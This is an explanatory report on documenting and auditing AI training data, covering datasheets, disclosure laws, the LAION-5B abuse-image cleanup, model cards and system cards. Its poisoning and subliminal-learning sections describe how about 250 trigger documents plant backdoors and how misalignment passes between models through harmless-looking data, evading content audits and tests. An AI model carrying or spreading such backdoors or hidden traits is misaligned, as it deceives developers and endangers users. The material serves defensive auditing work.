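The 23 participants included working engineers and students. Each received a request from a fictional chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to detect faces on its security cameras and later to recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". They also received a sample of the training data, 171 photographs of faces that Boyd had chosen so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. Everyone spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud while planning how to use the data, then answered questions that led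 up to a direct one about ethical or legal issues.

Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue before the questions began, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven were reading the datasheet at the time. Ten of the 11 read at least part of it, which surprised Boyd, who had made plans in case most people ignored it. Four people, all with a datasheet, suggested replacing the dataset.

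The result is encouraging but weak. If datasheets had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. The method also counts only what people say, and some participants may have noticed a problem but not thought it relevant to the task. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about race and policing. The datasheet in the experiment was also candid, stating that the people in the photographs were mostly white and male and had not necessarily consented. An evasive datasheet might have no effect, or might reassure people who would otherwise have worried.

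Simply asking engineers about ethical issues now and then may work nearly as well, and Boyd suggests it could help a good deal. By the end of the questions, 22 of the 23 participants had named at least one issue. The only one who hadn't was the person who had received a datasheet and not read it.

### Disclosure duties in California and the EU

Datasheets are voluntary, but developers of generative AI now also have legal duties to describe their training data. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a developer must post a "high-level summary" on its website before it releases a generative system to Californians, even a free one, and the law reaches back to systems released since 2022. The summary covers twelve topics:

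- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are sometimes enough
- the types of data
- whether the data include material under copyright or other intellectual property rights
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
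- any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
- the period of collection, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used the data
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal point out in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) that the law, AB 2013, also applies to companies that fine-tune or substantially modify someone else's model. It sets no penalties of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

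The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary is more specific than the Californian list in places. For material collected from the web, for example, providers list the domains that supplied the most content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. Neither the EU duty nor the Californian one covers a fraud score like the welfare office's, because the system behind it does not generate content and performs only one task.

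The first Californian summaries contain little that an outsider could check. OpenAI describes its systems together and divides the data into broad groups: public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says collection began around 2018. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, also lists broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator could not tell from either list whether a particular drawing was in the training data, and AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Orr (2026) adds in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that OpenAI's disclosure does not let readers compare how the data might affect different groups of people. The datasheet for BookCorpus, by contrast, gives the website, the selection rule and the number of books in each main genre.

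### xAI's challenge

Three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The company argues that forcing it to disclose trade secrets takes its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint as saying that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In later filings, xAI maintained that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. It also objects that the law's wording is too vague and that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.

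On 4 March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its datasets or methods to be especially sensitive compared with those of its competitors. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that his order criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". On free speech, Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the state may regulate more easily than other speech. He did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

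xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers still have to publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only the temporary suspension, but its effects could spread. The Institute for Law & AI warns that xAI's arguments about commercial speech, if the court accepted them, would call into question other AI transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

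California and xAI disagree about how much the law makes developers reveal. California argues that AB 2013 asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. Vaguer summaries strengthen that defence but are less useful to the public. California also argues that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from, although the Institute for Law & AI notes that the statute does not require developers to report on bias.

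### What without why

Orr doubts that more detail of the same kind would solve the problem, because a list of contents shows what a developer included but not why, and people need the reasons to contest a decision. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run crawlers, programs that collect web pages for training, but outsiders don't know how these programs find new pages or which ones they collect first. These choices can matter a great deal, since research has found that crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites of established institutions. Orr also complains that documentation usually turns a messy series of decisions into a tidy story after the fact, so readers can't see that developers could have decided differently.

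The criticism applies to the welfare office too. Suppose it trained its fraud model only on applications that investigators had opened. A summary giving the number of files and their dates would be correct, but it would leave out why investigators opened them. If most were opened after anonymous tips from neighbours, the model may have learned whom neighbours report. Knowing about the tips would help a rejected applicant's lawyer far more than knowing the dates.

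Orr's argument is more convincing against the legal summaries than against datasheets. AB 2013 requires developers to give reasons mainly where they cleaned or processed the data. A datasheet includes questions about why the team created the dataset, why information is missing and how the team chose a sample, and the Partnership on AI suggests asking what a dataset includes "and why". But a team can still give a respectable reason instead of the real one.

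### From provenance to behaviour

Good provenance records can establish that a licence forbids commercial use, or that nobody asked the writers whose books are in BookCorpus for consent. They can also reveal gaps in coverage. The books in BookCorpus were all free and made up about 2% of the books on Smashwords in 2014, so a developer who wants a model for legal or medical text knows to look elsewhere. However, provenance records will not reveal wrong labels or deliberately planted examples, so someone has to look for those in the data itself.

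Whether a gap in the data will cause errors in the model is much less certain. Boyd's participants mostly agreed that a dataset of white men was a problem for the jewellery chain, but they disagreed about what a good dataset would be. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one person wanted them to match the population of criminals. Only two proposed choosing the mix that would make the system equally accurate for everyone, and finding that mix requires testing the model. Gebru and colleagues cite a well-known test of this kind, in which three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about as many as a third of darker-skinned women. The researchers discovered this by running the programs on photographs, without the makers' training records.

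Provenance still helps testers decide what to test, and it can show that the existing test was too small. Suppose the welfare office's records show that only 40 of its 10,000 held-out applications came from self-employed people, and that the model got four of those wrong. The measured error rate is 10%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 24%. The office would need more applications from self-employed people, with reliable findings for each, before it could say how well the model works for them.

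## Auditing the data and knowing what a clean audit leaves open

The welfare office's register lists the sources of the texts for its letter summariser, but someone has to open the files to find out what they contain. An auditor can read a random sample, search for a particular problem, run an automated filter over everything, or bring in an outside specialist with access to the complete data. The right choice depends mainly on how common the problem is and whether anyone knows what it looks like.

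### What a random sample can rule out

Random samples work well for finding common problems, including ones nobody thought to look for. Suppose the office draws 300 of its old fraud cases at random and asks a second investigator to check the labels. If 12 labels are wrong, the error rate in the sample is 4%, and the rate in the whole dataset is probably between 2% and 7%. That is precise enough to decide whether to relabel the data.

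Rare problems are much harder to detect. If a share *p* of the documents is bad, a random sample of *n* documents contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean sample, the usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a sample would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean sample of 3,000 documents therefore puts the bound at 0.1%, so a dataset of a billion documents could still plausibly contain as many as a million bad ones.

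The table shows how quickly sampling loses its power in a dataset of that size.

| Bad documents in a billion | Chance that a random sample of 10,000 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 250 | 0.25% | 12 million |

At one document a minute, a full-time reader would need about 100 years for 12 million documents.

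Good provenance records can make the task much smaller. Suppose they show that 100,000 of the billion documents came from a website that anyone can edit. If all 250 bad documents are among these, a random sample of 1,200 from that source has a 95% chance of including at least one, though the auditor has to pick the right source. Sampling also works better on small datasets. If the collection the office downloaded for its summariser holds only 20,000 texts, 250 bad ones make up 1.25% of it, and a random sample of 240 gives the same 95% chance.

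All of this assumes that the reader recognises a bad document on sight.

### How a researcher found illegal images in LAION-5B

The non-profit LAION built the dataset LAION-5B from 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. The dataset was far too large for anyone to check by hand, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Before releasing it, LAION ran what it called "rigorous filters" to detect and remove illegal content.

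The filters missed some child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported hundreds of known images in the dataset, as well as new ones that outside experts then confirmed. The news site 404 Media gives the totals as 3,226 suspected cases, 1,008 of them confirmed. Even a random sample of a million links would have had only a 16% chance of including any of the 1,008 confirmed cases.

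Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, ran a targeted search instead. According to 404 Media, he started with a tip and entries that LAION's own classifier had flagged. He checked them with PhotoDNA, a tool that computes a perceptual hash of each picture. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes the picture, so it can match altered copies of images that child-protection organisations have already catalogued. He then used each match to search for similar pictures. In one segment of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches led to 2,773 search results. Most US institutions cannot legally view such images, so the team sent its candidates to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to confirm.

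Thiel searched where illegal images were most likely to be, so his count is a minimum and cannot be used to estimate how many are in the rest of the dataset.

Other people had noticed the problem earlier. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023, and Thiel told Tech Policy Press that an outsider had reported the content but nobody had acted. Collecting existing complaints about a dataset and assigning someone to follow them up would therefore be a low-effort addition to any audit.

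### Cleaning the dataset

LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as it learned of the findings. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version (LAION, 2024) after comparing the dataset with 16.2 million hashes of known images and links from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre, and with another 3,114 hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. LAION thinks most of the others were probably dead.

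LAION's figures also show how much a list of known images can miss. The two organisations' lists matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089, almost half, matched only Thiel's much shorter list. Some of these may have been images that nobody had catalogued. Others may have been altered copies of known images, which LAION could not match to the originals because it compared exact files and did not use perceptual hashes.

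LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of illegal links and says this refutes claims that there were many thousands. But the figure covers only material that LAION's partners knew about in July 2024, so the total could be higher.

A classifier can catch images that are on no list, but using one can mean removing far more links. LAION also removed every link that its classifier had scored above 0.95 for unsafe content and whose caption contained suspicious keywords. This removed 65 million links, or roughly 29,000 for each of the 2,236 found by list matching. Yet 92 suspected images that Thiel had supplied scored below 0.95, so this filter would have missed them. LAION concluded that the best current filters are not reliable enough alone, and it recommends that anyone who collects data from the web also get hash lists from expert organisations.

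Thiel could do this work without LAION's permission because the dataset was public. LAION points out that nobody can inspect the data of most commercial models in the same way. An outside auditor of a private dataset needs all the files, because a developer that chooses the sample can leave out the worst material. The auditor and developer should agree in advance who hears about a serious finding first. LAION complained that it learned of the Stanford report from journalists one day before publication, which delayed its response.

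Cleaning the dataset didn't change any model that developers had already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but also wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An organisation that audits its data after training therefore has to decide whether to retrain, and to decide sensibly, it needs to know which models used the affected files.

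### Why 250 documents can matter

An illegal image is a problem regardless of its effect on the model. Experiments also show that a few hundred documents among many millions can change how a model behaves if someone writes them for that purpose. This is called data poisoning. The aim is often to create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input.

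In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested earlier research's assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text. With three random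 seeds for each combination, this made 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, making the models produce gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again largely determined success, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

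The study has important limits. Its largest model was small by commercial standards. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found more complex backdoors harder to plant. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

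Later evidence on whether poisoning survives further training is mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors planted in the first stage of training survived clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned text made models favour one named entity over another, but fine-tuning shrank the effect to about 40% of its original size in a model with 65 million parameters and to under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The two results may be compatible. A general preference comes up in ordinary text, so ordinary fine-tuning can correct it, but clean data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger.

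Testing the model doesn't make up for a weak data audit, because testers who don't know the trigger will see normal behaviour. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 would miss all of them 99.75% of the time. A targeted search does better when the poison has a recognisable form. For example, a simple filter could find long runs of gibberish, but it would have much less to detect if the attacker wrote ordinary prose.

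Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to act first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This advantage only helps a developer that has kept the data and has some idea of what to look for. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists data auditing as one of four defences, alongside securing the developer's computers, testing the model, and monitoring it in use, and describes all four as "significantly underdeveloped". It also describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 trained on, which gave users a way around the model's safeguards.

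### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Unlike poisoned documents, data generated by another model may contain nothing that a careful reader could object to, even in principle. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They call this subliminal learning and first reported it in 2025.

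In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation, and fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model but was never given the owl instruction. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable change.

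The same thing happened with a more worrying trait, misalignment. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on insecure computer code, after which it often gave harmful answers its developers would not want. They then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In another version, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless. About 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder.

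An audit of the content would not have caught this. The researchers read the most common outputs and asked another model to look for hidden references, but neither method reliably found any. Putting the data in a model's prompt instead of training on them also had no effect.

The trait passed only between models that started from the same internal numbers or closely matched ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, could influence each other, but GPT-4.1 nano and the open model Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably do so. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Training the teacher moves its internal numbers a little in some direction. If an identical student then takes a small step towards imitating any of the teacher's outputs, its numbers move partly in the same direction or, in rare cases, at a right angle to it. The student therefore usually improves slightly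 at whatever the teacher learned, even when the outputs concern something else, though the theorem does not guarantee a large effect.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. In their experiments on open models, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the prompt included the standard instructions from its training, but in only 13% without them, against a baseline of 9%.

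This objection weakens the case for general alarm, but it doesn't show what happened in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent results. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not repeat their analysis on those models. The welfare office might well use LoRA too, because it is cheap.

Two further studies give reasons not to rely on content screening. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more harmful in small models.

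If the office buys synthetic letters to train its summariser, it should therefore find out which model generated them and which base model that model was built on. If the summariser has the same base, the office should test the generating model's behaviour as well as read the letters. The entry for generated text in the office's register could be the only sign that this test is needed, even if it seems to be there only for licensing.

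### Checking a developer's account from outside

All the methods described so far require access to the data files. A customer, regulator or author who has only the developer's description needs another way to check it. There are three main approaches, two of which require the developer's cooperation.

To provide a proof of training data, the developer publishes a hash of its dataset before training, saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and logs the data used between copies. An auditor later picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to research on "proof of learning".

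Checking a few stretches costs much less than repeating the whole run. If the $28.8 million run from the earlier example had 1,000 equal stretches, repeating ten would cost $288,000. If the developer secretly used other data in 100 of the stretches, the ten checks would have a 65% chance of including at least one of those. If the developer used other data in only one stretch, which could easily hold 250 documents, the chance would be 1%. Even if the auditor repeated that stretch, the change might look like an ordinary rounding difference. Developers are also likely to object to letting the auditor see both their data and their unfinished models.

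A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its input data. Akgül and colleagues apply this to fine-tuning with LoRA. The developer commits to a list of data sources, licences and processing steps, and the system then generates a proof that each model update followed the declared procedure and used the declared data. Generating the proof took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds per training step, so proving 5,000 steps one after another would take between 23 and 43 hours. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. The method requires simplified arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

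A false proof is extremely unlikely to pass if the cryptography is sound. The computation required is a bigger concern, since these figures are for training a small add-on, and training a large model from scratch takes vastly more. Like a matching hash, a valid proof identifies the files but doesn't show that the list of sources and licences is true or that the data haven't been poisoned.

If a developer won't cooperate, a data owner can examine only the finished model. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on, and a membership test uses this tendency to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. Such tests take fairly little computation, but many need the model's word probabilities, which commercial services often hide.

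In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how badly such tests can fail. They fine-tuned a model on 7,000 real conversations between patients and doctors from an online clinic. They then imagined that the clinic suspected theft and that the trainer claimed to have used only conversations written by ChatGPT. On the test they tried, a lower score is supposed to indicate training data. The clinic's conversations scored higher than ChatGPT's in every version of the experiment, so the test would have wrongly cleared the trainer. When the trainer paraphrased the clinic's conversations before using them, for example, the average scores were 0.411 for the clinic's and 0.115 for ChatGPT's.

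Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the comparison between ChatGPT's conversations and real ones. ChatGPT's are simpler and more predictable, so a model gives them a high probability whether or not it trained on them. The same difficulty affects any claim about a test's error rate. To measure how often a test raises false alarms, the owner needs texts that closely resemble the disputed ones and that the developer certainly did not use. Such texts are often unavailable, and without them the owner can't interpret the results. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the test will flag about 50 of 1,000 documents that the developer never used, so 50 flags are no evidence of copying. Akgül and colleagues cite theoretical work that goes further, concluding that membership tests can't reliably confirm or refute that a developer used a specific record.

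Huang and colleagues propose testing whether a model was trained on a whole dataset instead of testing for individual texts. Their method collects a large amount of text from the suspect model and measures how closely the text resembles the owner's data in vocabulary and meaning, compared with independent data on the same subject. In experiments on medical and legal data, it detected the use of a dataset even after paraphrasing. But it cannot show that any particular patient's conversation was in the training data, and it needs independent data that make a fair comparison. The researchers also warn that the technique could help someone extract private information from a model.

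The welfare office is in a better position than the clinic because it can set conditions before it buys a model. It can require the vendor to publish a hash of the training data before training starts and to let an auditor choose which parts of the training run to repeat. If the vendor has already trained the model without publishing a hash, the office can still ask to inspect the data, but it will have to trust the vendor that these are the files used in training.

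## Writing and checking a model card

A vendor that keeps its training data private will often still provide a model card, and the welfare office has to write one for the fraud model it trained itself. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format, which fits on one or two pages, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wrote that systematic errors had until then become known only after a model was in use and the people it affected had reported them.

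### The nine fields

Mitchell and colleagues suggest nine fields, which a team may adapt. For each field, the table shows a vague entry and a useful one. The details about the fraud model are invented.

| Field | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | "Neural network for fraud detection" | Version 1.2 of 14 March, with its hash; adds rent data to version 1.1; an address for complaints |
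| Intended use | "Supports caseworkers" | Selects new applications for a human investigator to open. Not for refusing or stopping a benefit, and not for other cities |
| Factors | "We considered fairness" | Errors may vary with age, sex, household type, self-employment and country of birth. Results cover all of these except country of birth, which the office does not record |
| Metrics | "Accuracy: 89.5%" | Share of wrongful applications missed and share of sound ones flagged, at a score threshold of 0.7, because investigators can open about 1,350 files a year |
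| Evaluation data | "Held-out data" | 10,000 applications, 500 of them wrongful, separated from the training data by household |
| Training data | "Historical applications" | The other 30,000 applications from 2019 to 2022, with each group's share and a link to the datasheet |
| Quantitative analyses | "Performs well across groups" | Both error rates for each group and for chosen pairs of groups, with the number of cases and a margin of error |
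| Ethical considerations | "We take ethics seriously" | A wrong flag delays payment by three weeks, which is worst for applicants without savings; the office pays them an advance |
| Caveats and recommendations | "Results may vary" | The test included only 40 self-employed people; do not use the score for them before a larger test |

The vague entry for metrics is true but misleading. In the earlier invented test, the model gets 8,950 of the 10,000 applications right (400 wrongful ones and 8,550 sound ones), an accuracy of 89.5%. A model that never flagged anyone would get 9,500 right, an accuracy of 95%.

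Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all four error rates that can be calculated from such counts. The fraud model misses 20% of wrongful applications and flags 10% of sound ones. About 70% of its flags are wrong, and about 1% of the applications it passes are wrongful. The team should also say which of these rates it tried hardest to reduce and why, since an investigator may worry most about missed cases and an applicant about false flags.

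A list of unsuitable uses helps most when it names mistakes that people are likely to make. One of the paper's two example cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card rules out using the model to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only how a face looked.

The factors section lists the characteristics that could plausibly affect the model's errors, then the ones the team tested. Characteristics that appear only on the first list are untested. The smile detector's errors could vary with skin type, lighting and camera, but the public dataset had usable labels only for age and gender, so the card gives results only for those two. The fraud model's errors may also depend on how its data was captured, for example if a scanner misread paper forms.

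The entry on training data can be short if the data are confidential, but it should at least give each group's share of the data. Under ethical considerations, the team describes who could be harmed, how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. If the team can't tell, Mitchell and colleagues ask it to write that it considered the risk and doesn't know.

### Why results need to be split by group

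Suppose a model is 95% accurate for nine-tenths of its users and 85% accurate for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 85% = 94%. Someone who saw only that figure would expect about six errors per hundred people, but the smaller group gets fifteen, three times as many as everyone else. Because that group is small, its accuracy could fall to 55%, little better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, and overall accuracy would still be 91%.

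The same arithmetic can recover a figure that a card leaves out. If a card reports 94% accuracy overall and 95% for a group that makes up 90% of the data, accuracy for everyone else must be (94 − 0.9 × 95) / 0.1 = 85%. Rounding makes this result less precise. The overall figure could be anything from 93.5% to 94.5%, which puts the missing figure between 80% and 90%.

Splitting results by one characteristic at a time can still hide disparities between smaller groups. If the fraud model wrongly flags 5% of younger men and older women but 15% of older men and younger women, and the four groups are equally large, the rate is 10% for men, women, younger people and older people. A card with only those four figures would show no disparity. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated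 against Black women, since it hired many women and many Black people. But it hired white women as secretaries and Black men for its factories.

Every further split leaves fewer cases in each group. Five characteristics with two values each make 32 combinations. The office's 9,500 sound test applications would average about 300 per combination, enough to measure a 10% error rate to within three or four percentage points. The 500 wrongful applications would average about 16, far too few to measure what share the model misses. The office therefore has to choose the combinations that matter most, preferably before it sees the results, and say in the card which ones it could not measure.

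Evaluating a model by group also requires information about who belongs to which group. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people chose for themselves. If someone else assigned the labels, they want the card to make that clear.

The second example card splits a model's results by identity term. The model, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scores how "toxic" an online comment is. The split results show that the first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already noticed, and that the fifth version treated such terms much more evenly. The team tested both versions on artificial sentences that differed only in the identity term. This makes the comparison fair, but the sentences cover a narrow range of comments. Performance changed so much between versions that a card for the first would be badly out of date for the fifth.

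### System cards for frontier models

A general-purpose model has too many uses for a single set of error rates to describe it. Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, publish system cards. These cover both the model and the safeguards around it, and focus on whether the system is safe to release.

A recent example is the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The two may respond differently to a request for help with a cyberattack, so a test result means little unless the card specifies which one the testers used.

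The sections that *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses have little in common with the nine fields. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, the safeguards, and the model's behaviour as an agent, including its resistance to hidden instructions in the material it reads. They also include an assessment of the model's welfare and a capabilities report from the outside evaluator METR. Mowshowitz describes the section on alignment risk, the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions, as a "delta", or an update to an earlier assessment, so a reader who wants the full assessment presumably needs the earlier document too.

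If the welfare office built its letter summariser on Claude, such a card would help the office judge the risk of misuse. But it would not show how often the summariser leaves out a deadline, or whether this happens more often when the applicant writes poor Dutch. The office would have to measure that itself and write its own model card, using the system card as a reference.

System cards also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June. Two days later the company corrected figures in three sections that had been labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and changed the setting reported as Fable's best on one test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 followed on 1 September, and version 5.2 replaced 5.1 ten weeks later.

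### Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

Model cards and system cards began as voluntary documents, but the EU AI Act requires similar documentation for high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, so the fraud model would probably count. The provider must prepare the technical documentation before the system goes into use and keep it up to date. If the office built the model for its own use, the office is the provider.

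Annex IV of the Act lists the contents. They include:

- the system's purpose, version and instructions for use
- the design choices, with their reasons and assumptions
- the training data, with their provenance, labelling and cleaning, in the form of datasheets
- the test methods and results, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the expected accuracy, overall and for the particular groups on whom the system will be used
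- the arrangements for human oversight
- the management of risks, later changes to the system, and the plan for monitoring it in use

The documentation required by Annex IV is close to a model card, a datasheet and a development record combined. The provider must keep it for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but need not publish it. A rejected applicant therefore gains less from it than from a public model card.

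Besides publishing a summary of training content, providers of general-purpose models must document the model's design, training and testing for the authorities. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. These duties follow the same timetable as the summary, with enforcement since August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

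The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date this duty would start to apply to high-risk systems such as the fraud model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. An office planning for this duty should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act.

### How complete the cards are

The largest early survey of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined the models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022 and is now mostly of historical interest. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations, 15% on evaluation and 2% on environmental impact. Sections on evaluation and limitations were more common among the 100 most downloaded models, at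 47% and 39%.

In an automated topic analysis, only 27% of evaluation sections presented performance figures, which would be about 4% of all cards. These figures tended to be averages over a whole test set, which can hide poor performance for a particular group. Most of the few sections on environmental impact (542 of 639) came from tools that write the text automatically, so developers seem most willing to document what takes them no effort.

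Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a card makes a model more popular. They chose 42 widely used models with no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee among the researchers spent about 40 minutes writing a detailed card for each. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the models without new cards. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a plausible range from 11% to 48%.

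The overall result is inconclusive, and the larger batch showed no effect. The researchers suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell on 24 November 2022, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain the difference well. Downloads are also an odd measure of a card's value, because a frank list of limitations should lead some people to choose another model.

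More recent cards have different gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five frontier models. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% bias, often superficially. The sample is too small and mixed to show how much the typical card has improved since 2022. The paper also found 947 different section titles, with usage information under 97 of them, so someone who searches a card for "intended use" and finds nothing should keep reading.

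Mamirov and colleagues then scored the public documentation of 50 models. An automated system searched the web for material on each topic, and three language models classified the coverage by vote as detailed, superficial or absent. Safety topics carried the most weight. Coverage of tests for deceptive behaviour was worth 4 points per model, or 200 in all, and the 50 models lost 148 of them. They lost 124 of 200 points on hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

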